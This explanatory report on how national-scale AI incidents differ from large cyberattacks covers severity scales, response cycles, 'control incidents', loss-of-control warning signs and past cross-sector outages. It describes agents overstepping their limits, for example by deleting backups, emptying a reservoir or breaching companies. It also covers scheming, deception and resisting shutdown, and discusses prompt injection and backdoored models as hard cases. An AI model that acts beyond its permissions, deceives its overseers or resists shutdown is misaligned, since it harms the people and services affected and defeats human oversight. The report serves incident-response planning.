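# National-scale AI incidents and how they differ from large cyberattacks

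## How governments define and grade large cyberattacks

A national-scale AI incident is a failure or attack involving AI systems that disrupts essential services in several sectors at once and needs decisions from central government. Nobody has established that one has happened, but large cyberattacks have, and governments have developed definitions, severity scales and response procedures for them. The officials who handle cyberattacks would probably also be the first to handle an AI incident, and they would start from their existing procedures.

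### Some terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, and only slightly from rules a programmer wrote. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots, which take in text and produce text. On its own, such a model does not change anything outside the conversation.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts and networks. A chatbot asked why a server is slow will suggest causes, while an agent can log in, read the server's records, change a setting, check the result and try something else. The damage an agent can do therefore depends a good deal on which passwords and permissions people give it.

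Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model, and the developer can no longer switch off every copy.

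Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, finance, transport, health care and communications. The US government divides it into 16 sectors. Many of them would struggle without electricity, Andrew Faulhaber notes in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS. The country's electricity comes from more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids. Private companies own and run most American infrastructure, and Faulhaber says only some regulation, contract terms and emergency powers oblige them to cooperate with the government.

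### How a conventional cyberattack unfolds

A conventional cyberattack is a deliberate intrusion or disruption that people direct and in which AI plays no essential part. In an intrusion, the attackers typically enter a network, establish a foothold, move through the network, and then cause the effect they intended.

The attackers first need a way in. US-CERT's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), the instructions for reporting incidents to the US government's computer emergency team, list the usual routes: an email with a malicious attachment or link, a malicious website, an infected flash drive, brute-force guessing of passwords, or a fake copy of a legitimate service. Once inside, the attackers establish a foothold, meaning a way to come back, for instance by installing hidden software or taking over a user's account.

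US-CERT grades the depth of an intrusion in seven levels, which follow the route attackers take as they move further in. The first is the outer edge of the business network, followed by ordinary office computers, and then the administrators' machines and the servers that decide who may log in where. The next levels are the relay machines between office and plant, the control-room screens, the controllers that run the equipment and, at the deepest level, safety systems such as fire suppression.

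The effect of an attack comes last, after the intruder has gained access. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the intruder steals credentials on the business network, then uses them to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy physical equipment.

Some attacks skip stages. Attackers don't need to break into a website to flood it with connection requests from hijacked computers. Attackers who tamper with a supplier's software before it ships get into many customers' networks at once, which is one way a break-in at a single company becomes a national problem. The stages can also be far apart in time, because attackers can gain a foothold and save it for later. Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told a congressional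 committee in January 2024 that Chinese groups, including one known as Volt Typhoon, were digging into American infrastructure to be ready to attack in a major crisis. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision of the US plan for coordinating the response to such attacks, reprints her remark.

### The standard response cycle

SP 800-61 revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, is the current edition of the incident-response handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The response it describes amounts to five activities: detect, contain, remove, restore and learn.

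To detect an attack, software first filters an enormous volume of events down to a number that analysts can review. The analysts compare the remaining events with preset criteria and declare an incident if the criteria are met. To contain the attack, responders may move an infected computer to an isolated network or ask an internet provider to block a flood of traffic. They then remove the intruder by deleting malicious software, disabling hijacked accounts and fixing the weaknesses that let the attackers in. Finally, they check backups for signs of compromise, restore systems from the clean ones and bring essential services back in the right order.

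These activities can conflict. Responders sometimes let an intruder continue inside a monitored enclosure so they can gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the intruder may use the time to reach other systems.

When NIST published the previous edition of its incident response guide in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and most were over within a day or two, so reviewing them afterwards was enough. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and NIST advises organizations to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

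All of this advice is for a single organisation. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025), a study of European Union law, likewise observes that both the research and the frameworks have treated incidents as something that happens to an organisation. A hospital that follows the NIST guide exactly can still have little guidance when the power and the telephones fail at the same time as its own computers.

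### The US severity scale

The United States has a separate scale for events of that size. It dates from the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (July 2016), usually called PPD-41. The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

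The federal cybersecurity centres turned this into the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which has six levels. The numbers below follow the 2016 annexes to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, and the colours and content follow US-CERT.

| Level | Name | Expected effect on health and safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
|---|---|---|
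| 0 | Baseline (white) | None: the event is unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
| 1 | Low (green) | Unlikely |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Possible |
| 3 | High (orange) | Likely, and demonstrable |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Likely, and significant (public confidence no longer counts) |
| 5 | Emergency (black) | An imminent threat to infrastructure services, government or lives |

Level 5 is the nearest thing in American practice to a definition of a national cyber catastrophe. An event belongs there if it "poses an imminent threat to the provision of wide-scale critical infrastructure services", to "national government stability", or to "the lives of U.S. persons". The 2016 annexes use "security" instead of "stability" and "citizens" instead of "persons".

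Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant and trigger the federal coordination arrangements. CISA calls the schema a qualitative baseline for discussion, and it does not use a formula. It is meant for use inside government rather than as a public alarm. Soon after its release, a former official explained in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that it exists to tell senior people quickly how bad an incident is.

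The levels depend on an incident's consequences, not its cause. Incidents caused by a criminal gang, a careless contractor and a faulty update would all get the same level if the expected harm were the same, provided that each counted as a cyber incident. In principle, this makes AI incidents easier to grade, because nobody needs to establish what the AI system was doing, or why, before choosing a level.

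However, US-CERT's scoring method, which feeds into the levels, does consider the type of actor, along with recoverability and how far other sectors depend on the victim. The 2016 annexes also list "observed actions" (engagement, presence, effect) beside the levels, and these seem to describe the stages of an intrusion.

Britain includes the cause in its definition. The top category in the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, the scale that the National Cyber Security Centre has used since 2018, is a "national cyber emergency", and its description begins with a cyber attack that causes sustained disruption. The practical result resembles the American one, because an incident in that category is highly likely to activate COBR, the UK government's crisis committee, according to the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure*. A separate British body, the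 Cyber Monitoring Centre, grades events from 1 to 5 by financial impact. It counts the organisations that lost £1,000 or more and adds up the total loss, IT Brew (2025) reported. This method suits insurers better than emergency planners, because a water failure that endangered many people but cost little would score low.

### What counts as national-scale

None of these scales has a level reserved for incidents that affect several sectors and most of the country. The closest official wording may be in a reporting policy of Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), which defines a "National Cyber Incident" as one whose serious impacts need a coordinated response from several agencies. But theft of important intellectual property can qualify under that policy even if it disrupts no services.

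This report uses a narrower definition of a national-scale incident: an event that disrupts essential services in two or more sectors across much of a country and that the affected operators cannot handle alone.

The standard for a national-scale event overlaps with level 5 of the American schema, but the two are not the same. Suppose a city loses power for two weeks. Water pumps stop, clinics close, card payments fail, and the local utility needs outside help. Several sectors are down and their operators cannot cope, but the event is not national-scale because the rest of the country carries on. It could still be a terrible disaster, and if hackers had caused it, it could reach level 5, where a threat to lives is sufficient.

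A week-long systems failure at a bank with customers across the country would not meet the test either. The disruption would be nationwide, but it would stay within finance, and people with accounts at other banks could still buy food. The failure would meet the test if other banks or the card networks ran their payments through that bank, because shops, pharmacies and petrol stations would then stop taking payments too.

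By contrast, the telecommunications scenario in the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry in Britain's national register of risks, meets the definition fairly easily. In it, broadband, landlines and mobile networks fail for up to 72 hours, possibly for weeks or months, and people without a connection cannot reach the emergency services. There is no agreed number for "much of a country" in the definition, so people could disagree about whether a failure affecting a third of the population qualifies.

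### Five assumptions behind the response

Raunak and Cihon (2026), two US officials working on AI standards, presented the NIST response cycle in *AI Incident Management* in May 2026 and asked whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether AI incidents are different. The answers depend on what the guidance assumes. No official document lists its assumptions, but five of them underlie ordinary practice, and each already had exceptions before AI was involved.

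1. There is an adversary. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of an incident, and an attacker is behind all seven. Yet PPD-41 itself opens by naming malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity. British rules on network security go further: guidance from Northern Ireland's Department of Finance counts accidental events as incidents in so many words. The law already had room for an incident without an enemy, even if the examples and the habits of responders mostly did not.

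2. The adversary came in from outside. This one was plainly imperfect. Dishonest or careless employees are an old problem, and US-CERT has a category, "improper usage", for authorised users who break the rules. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to plan for malicious insiders at their service providers as well.

3. The adversary leaves recognisable traces. Responders look for "indicators of compromise", such as known malicious files or odd logins, and much of the time they find them. But an anomaly can be harmless, and working out how far an incident has spread is, by NIST's own account, often among the hardest parts of the job. A shallow search can leave the intruder at work on machines that nobody checked. US-CERT's form accepts "unknown" for both the route in and the location.

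4. Removing the adversary and restoring the systems ends the incident. Usually it does, but against a very skilled intruder, responders may have to replace the hardware of every compromised machine, because they cannot be sure that cleaning it worked. Sometimes restoration does not help at all. US-CERT has a "not recoverable" category, with the example of sensitive data that someone has stolen and posted publicly. Nobody can restore a secret from a backup.

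5. Naming the adversary permits deterrence, through criminal charges, sanctions or retaliation. CISA makes attribution (establishing who or what caused an incident, and whether it was intended) part of the response itself, together with holding the perpetrators accountable. This was perhaps the shakiest of the five. Most incidents with malicious software never lead to a prosecution, as the NIST guide concedes, and the Cabinet Office warns that after a telecoms attack it may be hard to tell a state from a criminal or an activist. Governments took more than seven months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. And the United States and its allies had already named Volt Typhoon in May 2023, eight months before Easterly described it as still digging in. That does not make naming useless, since nobody can count the attacks that fear of exposure prevented.

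## Four ways an AI system can be involved

Responders to a cyberattack usually start from the assumption that someone meant to cause it. Much of their usual response still applies when that person used an AI system to carry out the attack, or attacked one. It applies less well when the AI system started the incident itself, or when it broke down and too many organisations were relying on it. Officials and researchers have not settled on terms for these differences. The Future Society's (2026) report on preventing and preparing for serious AI incidents lists "inconsistent and unclear" definitions first among the problems it identifies.

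### Tool, target, source and shared dependency

An AI system is a tool when attackers use it to plan, automate or enlarge an attack and it does more or less what they want. In August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens S7 controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. The attackers had disguised the scripts as monitoring software, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). An attack like this may look entirely conventional to its victim.

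An AI system is a target when an attacker hijacks, corrupts, steals or disables it. Raunak and Cihon's examples include stealing a model, poisoning its training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

An AI system is the source of an incident when it takes significant actions that breach its limits and that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. For example, an agent told to cut a company's cloud bill might delete another department's backups.

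An AI system is a shared dependency when many organisations rely on the same model or service, so its failure affects them all at once. If hospitals, banks and railways all use one company's model, an outage disrupts them at about the same time, whether the cause was a hacker, a bad update or a burst pipe in the data centre. This role concerns how far a failure spreads, whatever its cause, so it can combine with any of the other roles.

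In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published AI guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, with three categories of risk. Two of them, "attacks using AI" and "attacks targeting AI systems", closely match AI as a tool and AI as a target. The third, "failures in AI design and implementation", is much broader and covers any problem in the planning, execution or maintenance of an AI system that leads to malfunctions. Reed, in *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, gives autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability as common examples. This category therefore includes both an agent that escapes its limits and an image classifier that somebody forgot to retrain. Grouping them is fine for reducing risk in advance, since designers can work on both problems. In an emergency they have little in common, because the agent may still be acting, while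 the classifier can probably wait a few days.

DHS had no separate category for shared dependency. The Department of Energy's categories from the same year came slightly closer. According to Dark Reading's *Feds*, they were unintentional failures, adversarial attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI and compromise of the AI supply chain. But "compromise" suggests a deliberate act, and a supplier can also take down its customers by mistake.

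### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA officially defined the source role in a document that also sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies call this role an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI agent" is therefore an AI agent, not necessarily one smarter than people.

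According to the wording reprinted in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The agencies call an event a near-miss if it stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

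In a control incident, the agent's action is "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports. If an agent deletes a database because its operator or an intruder told it to, that is not a control incident, however bad the result.

In the NIST handbook, Nelson and colleagues use the definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 US law on federal information security. An occurrence qualifies if it "actually or imminently" jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies and procedures, or acceptable use policies.

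The statute does not mention an attacker. An agent that breaks its company's acceptable use policy would arguably fall under the clause on policies, so a lawyer could say that many control incidents were cybersecurity incidents all along. There are still differences:

- The statute is mostly about information and the systems that hold it. The agencies' examples of control incidents include moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.
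- A control incident requires a "significant" action, and the statute has no such minimum.
- An imminent breach is already an incident under the statute, whereas the agencies would call an imminent control incident a near-miss.

The agencies say that a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident.

Suppose a water company lets an agent schedule its pumps. If an intruder steals the agent's password and empties a reservoir, responders can follow the usual cycle and end by restoring the agent from a clean copy. Now suppose nobody broke in, and the agent emptied the reservoir because that was the cheapest way to meet its target for electricity costs. There are no malicious files to find, and a backup would restore the same agent with the same target and permissions. The company has to change what the agent can do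 or stop using it, and somebody should ask whether other water companies run the same agent.

When an AI agent breaks into another company's network, the same event is a control incident for the agent's operator and an intrusion for the other company. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and advises victims to report the intrusion to CISA and the police. That advice seems right, because the victim has somebody else's software in its network and no way of knowing why.

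### Why NIST may write separate guidance

NIST has to decide whether one handbook can cover all of these incidents. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", an adversary compromises an AI system's security. In an "AI-induced incident", the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm.

NIST may divide its incident-response handbook in a similar way, according to its summary of the workshop, Internal Report 8621. MeriTalk reported that the agency is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has not set any deadlines.

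The split exists because a technically secure system can still do harm. A hospital's model may recommend the wrong dose of a drug even though nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything. A handbook about keeping intruders out does not help much in that case, and doctors have the urgent job of finding the patients who received the wrong dose.

Here is roughly how the categories line up:

| Role | DHS guidelines (2024) | NIST working categories (May 2026) |
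|---|---|---|
| Tool | Attacks using AI | AI-induced incident (misuse) |
| Target | Attacks targeting AI systems | AI cybersecurity incident |
| Source | Failures in AI design and implementation | AI-induced incident (malfunction) |
| Shared dependency | No category of its own | No category of its own |

The tool role fits the NIST split badly. A company that loses money to an AI-written phishing email has had a cybersecurity incident by any normal standard, and its staff will consult the cybersecurity handbook. But the email counts as misuse under the working categories, in the same group as chatbots that make things up. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) notes that deceptive uses of AI fall outside the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, and asks what guidance suits an incident in which only the attacker used AI.

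Sean McGregor, who presented slides on the AI Incident Database at the same workshop, argued that misuse can also be a security incident. This happens when a company hosts a model that is supposed to refuse a criminal's request and the model carries it out. By the same reasoning, a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home does not cause a security incident, because no host's safeguards failed.

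Some of the workshop's findings apply to both sides of the split. An agent can have access to many tools and connected services, so isolating one computer may not stop it, whether or not an attacker has hijacked it. Models may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Vendors may hold the technical records that investigators need, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If NIST writes two parts, they will probably share a good deal of text.

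### Control incidents and loss of control

A control incident is an event that people can presumably end in most cases by switching something off. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain or stop a general-purpose AI system. The two terms are easy to confuse, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, adds to the confusion. As described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that an agent operating beyond its intended scope would seem to qualify.

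Researchers mostly use the term for something more serious. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) apply it to cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Their study for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

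The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adds a condition about repair. In its definition, the system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. The institute borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for early signs of a threat and issue graded warnings. It lists seven signs:

- scheming, which means pursuing other goals in secret while appearing to cooperate
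- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in a new situation
- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour

Level 0 on the institute's scale is normal operation, with none of these signs. There are five warning levels above it:

1. The signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
2. Isolated incidents occur in systems that are in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
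3. Several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
4. Incidents are widespread. Three or more signs coincide in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm occurs.
5. The means of control have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and there is large-scale harm with few options for containing it.

Only level 5 matches the institute's definition of loss of control. The lower levels are warnings, and a control incident could happen at any of them. One weakness of the scale is that it uses the setting as a guide to seriousness. Between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or testing. According to TechRadar, about half of these incidents reached an outside party. Such an incident could be rated level 1 because of its setting, even if its effects were close to level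 4.

The researchers behind Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and sorted them by severity and persistence. Severity is the number of people affected and the degree of harm. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. This gave them three degrees of loss of control:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that marks a national-level event in the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment.
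- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

A national-scale incident with an agent as its source would probably be Bounded loss of control. Most control incidents so far look like Deviation, which would not count as loss of control under the RAND and Institute for Security and Technology definitions if the operator could still step in. Apollo Research also accepts that an ordinary malfunction could set off the worse outcomes, even if the system's goals match its developers' intentions.

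Loss of control can also occur without a control incident. An attacker might hijack an agent, set it copying itself across networks and then find that nobody, including the attacker, can stop it. The agencies would not count this as a control incident, at least at the start, because somebody instructed the agent. Persistence seems a more useful measure for emergency planners, who need to know whether anyone can still stop the system and what stopping it would take.

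### Five hard cases

**An agent that obeys text planted in a document.** An attacker hides an order in an invoice, and the office agent that reads it sends the company's files to a stranger. The agencies count the action as instructed, so the agent is a target that the attacker has turned into a tool. This is sensible, since there is an adversary to find. But the classification depends on who wrote the text. If the agent reads a colleague's old memo about clearing out the archive and deletes the archive, the action would count as uninstructed, because no adversary was involved and the operator never asked for it. In both cases, the underlying fault is that the agent cannot reliably tell its operator's orders from other text, and engineers would probably fix it in the same way.

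**A model with a hidden backdoor.** The model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a date or a phrase, that somebody deliberately trained it to respond to. Here too, the agencies treat the model's actions as instructed. The model is a target, although the attack on it may have happened long before anyone installed it. During the incident it would look like a source, because agents would misbehave with no sign of an intruder. Restoring the model from a trusted copy would not help if the copy also contained the backdoor. If thousands of organisations ran the same model, it would also be a shared dependency, and this is perhaps the most worrying of the five cases.

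**A criminal's agent that exceeds its orders.** A gang tells its agent to lock one hospital's billing records, and the agent goes on to lock the systems of the hospital's suppliers. The agent was a tool in the attack on the hospital and the source of the attack on the suppliers. The gang also has a control incident of its own, because the agencies' definition doesn't require an operator to be law-abiding. The gang may be unable to call the agent off, so paying the ransom or arresting the gang might not end the attack.

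**A faulty model update.** A developer changes a model, and it starts giving wrong answers or stops answering. This is a failure of a shared dependency, with no attacker and perhaps no agent. It is not a control incident unless the update also makes agents breach their limits. It may not be a cybersecurity incident either, because the developer presumably had lawful authority to update its own model. An outage that stopped services in several sectors could therefore fall outside both official definitions, which is a fairly strong argument for Part B of the NIST handbook.

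**Outages from hurried patching.** AI tools find a large number of flaws in common software, engineers rush out patches, and some of the patches crash the systems they were meant to protect. None of the four roles fits, because the AI system did not attack anything, was not attacked, stayed within its task and did not fail. This is better treated as an ordinary software failure that AI helped cause. Responders need to withdraw the patch, and looking for a rogue agent would waste time. Central government would still want to know about the AI tools, because other organisations might be about to install the same patches.

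### What responders can know on the first day

All these categories are hard to apply during an incident because they depend on facts nobody has yet. To call an action uninstructed, investigators have to show that no one told the agent to take it, which is slow. Detection and disclosure have also been slow. TechRadar lists a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before the victim learns of the incident.

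The objection is right about the word "uninstructed", but it is otherwise weaker than it seems. Those delays come from quiet incidents, and they partly reflect how long companies took to notice or to tell anyone. People would notice a failure across several sectors almost immediately, even if its cause stayed unclear for weeks. Much of the early response also does not depend on the cause. Operators would isolate affected systems, cancel suspicious passwords and switch to manual operation whichever of the four roles the AI system played, and the US severity scale rates incidents by their consequences.

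Other decisions depend on the AI system's role and cannot wait for a full investigation. Officials have to decide whether to ask a developer to pause every copy of a model, whether restoring from backups is safe, and whether to treat the event as a hostile act by another country. They can consider several explanations at once and look for facts that distinguish them. If the failing organisations have nothing in common except one supplier's model, that suggests a shared dependency. If the harmful commands came from an agent's own account, the agent was involved, but an attacker may have been directing it. The developer's or operator's logs might show within hours whether that happened.

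Some wrong guesses also do more harm than others. Pausing a harmless agent interrupts service for some hours, which is usually bearable, although less so if the agent is running something essential. Blaming a foreign government for a software fault could be much harder to undo. It therefore makes sense to act early on a suspicion that an agent or a shared model is at fault, but to be slow to accuse another country.

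## Past disruptions that crossed sectors

Software and machines have disrupted several sectors at once without any AI agent. Six past disruptions each resemble some part of a possible AI incident: the Morris worm of 1988, the North American blackout of 2003, the Flash Crash of 2010, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. The Morris worm and the Flash Crash stayed mostly within one sector, but they show mechanisms that the larger events don't. Only WannaCry and NotPetya were clearly intended to cause damage.

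### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. The internet at the time linked a little over 60,000 computers, used mainly by American researchers.

Morris wanted to expose weak security. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice, according to the Second Circuit federal appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991). To stop copies from piling up, he programmed it to check whether a computer already had one and move on if the answer was yes. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a clean computer answer yes, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway after every seventh yes. He had badly underestimated how often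 the worm would check the same computer, so copies piled up and machines slowed down or crashed.

Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, found more faults in the worm's check for copies already running on a machine. A surplus copy kept guessing passwords for a while before it quit. The check could also fail completely on heavily loaded machines, where it was most needed.

The worm could enter a computer in four ways. It exploited flaws in two common programs, one for delivering mail (sendmail) and one for looking up users (fingerd). It also guessed passwords and exploited a feature that let trusted computers connect to each other without a password. Programmers at Berkeley sent out a first patch before six the next morning, but it fixed only the mail program, and that afternoon staff at Purdue University found patched machines infected again. More complete patches followed that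 evening. By Friday evening, two days after the worm's release, most sites had removed it.

Many sites responded by disconnecting from the internet, which protected them but also made things worse by cutting them off from the instructions for removing the worm. Morris had phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 am with three steps for stopping the worm. The network was so clogged that the warning took well over a day to get through.

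The usual estimate that the 1988 Morris worm infected 6,000 computers is poorly supported. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, a 1989 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, traces it to someone at MIT who estimated that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines there. The press then applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked around put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the total loss between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that it could have done so with a few changes to the program.

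The Morris worm is the standard example of a program that went beyond its author's intent, but it followed its instructions, including the one-in-seven rule that Morris wrote himself. It therefore resembles a control incident in the surprise it caused but not in its mechanism. The court also faced an easier question than an agent might raise. It held that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to get into the computers without permission, not that he meant to cause a loss. If an agent broke in without instructions, there might be no person who intended the break-in.

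### The blackout of August 2003

Early in the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The operators saw no sign of the failure on their screens. They kept trusting old data and so discounted phone calls about worsening conditions on their own grid, as The Register (2004) reported from the official findings. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off automatically.

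When a power line switches off, its load moves onto the remaining lines, which may then overload and switch off too, in a chain of failures called a cascade. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) dates the start of FirstEnergy's computer failures to 2:14 pm and the first of three power line losses to 3:05 pm. Another important line, Sammis-Star, failed just before 4:06 pm, and by 4:12 pm the grid across the region had broken into separate electrical islands. People had nearly two hours to notice the problem before it got out of control, and the grid broke apart about six minutes later.

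The cascade shut down 263 power plants, and investigators found no sign of terrorism or tampering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. About 50 million people lived in the affected area, in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The cascade stopped by itself once the grid had split up, and operators then restored power piece by piece. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's economic output fell by 0.7% in August.

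A bug in General Electric's software caused the alarm failure, and the company later supplied a fix, as CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reported. But NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the industry's reliability council, rejects both "the alarm processor failed" and the trees as causes. It attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people, such as those responsible for trimming the trees. That is a fair point about blame, and it would apply equally to a company that gave an AI agent too many permissions. The alarm failure still helps explain how the blackout happened, because the operators could not correct a problem they did not know about, and the people who phoned them could not persuade them to doubt their screens.

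The case therefore matters most for AI systems that monitor equipment or summarise its condition for operators. Such a system can do great harm without sending a wrong command if it keeps indicating that all is well after it has stopped working. The analogy is weaker for how failures spread, because the bug stayed in FirstEnergy's control room and the outage reached other areas through the physical grid.

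The blackout disrupted more essential services than any other case here, except perhaps NotPetya in Ukraine, because almost every service needs electricity. But the 50 million people affected were equal to only about a sixth of the US population at the time, and many of them were Canadian, so the blackout may not have been national-scale.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published a joint account that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

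At 2:32 pm the investment firm Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the firm wanted to protect its other holdings against a fall, according to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*. It used a program that sold, every minute, 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the sale was going, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

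That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. This raised trading volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program tied its sales to volume, which is usually sensible because heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. If volume rose in this way from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would raise its sales from 4,500 contracts a minute to 9,000, with no more real buyers than before.

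Many participants then withdrew from the market, leaving so few buyers that some securities traded at absurd prices, according to the summary of the regulators' findings in Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets spread the disruption from one market to the next within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading on the Chicago exchange stopped the slide there, and buyers returned.

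Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made the markets nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce before Waddell & Reed's large sale. The firm had no reason to want a crash while it was selling. In 2015 prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. How much his orders mattered is still disputed.

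This could happen without any trading program malfunctioning. The selling program did exactly what its users had instructed, and testing it alone would probably not have revealed the problem, which lay in how other programs responded to it. Agents from different companies could get into similar loops, for example if they all tried to buy the same scarce computing power and each bought faster because the price was rising.

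However, an exchange can stop trading for everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards, and a hospital or a water company has no equivalent options. The crash also stayed within finance and ended before most people outside finance had heard of it, so it is weak evidence about disruption to essential services.

### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted a computer's data and demanded payment to unlock it, began spreading on 12 May 2017. It moved between computers through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, so it mostly infected computers that nobody had updated or that were too old to receive the patch. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

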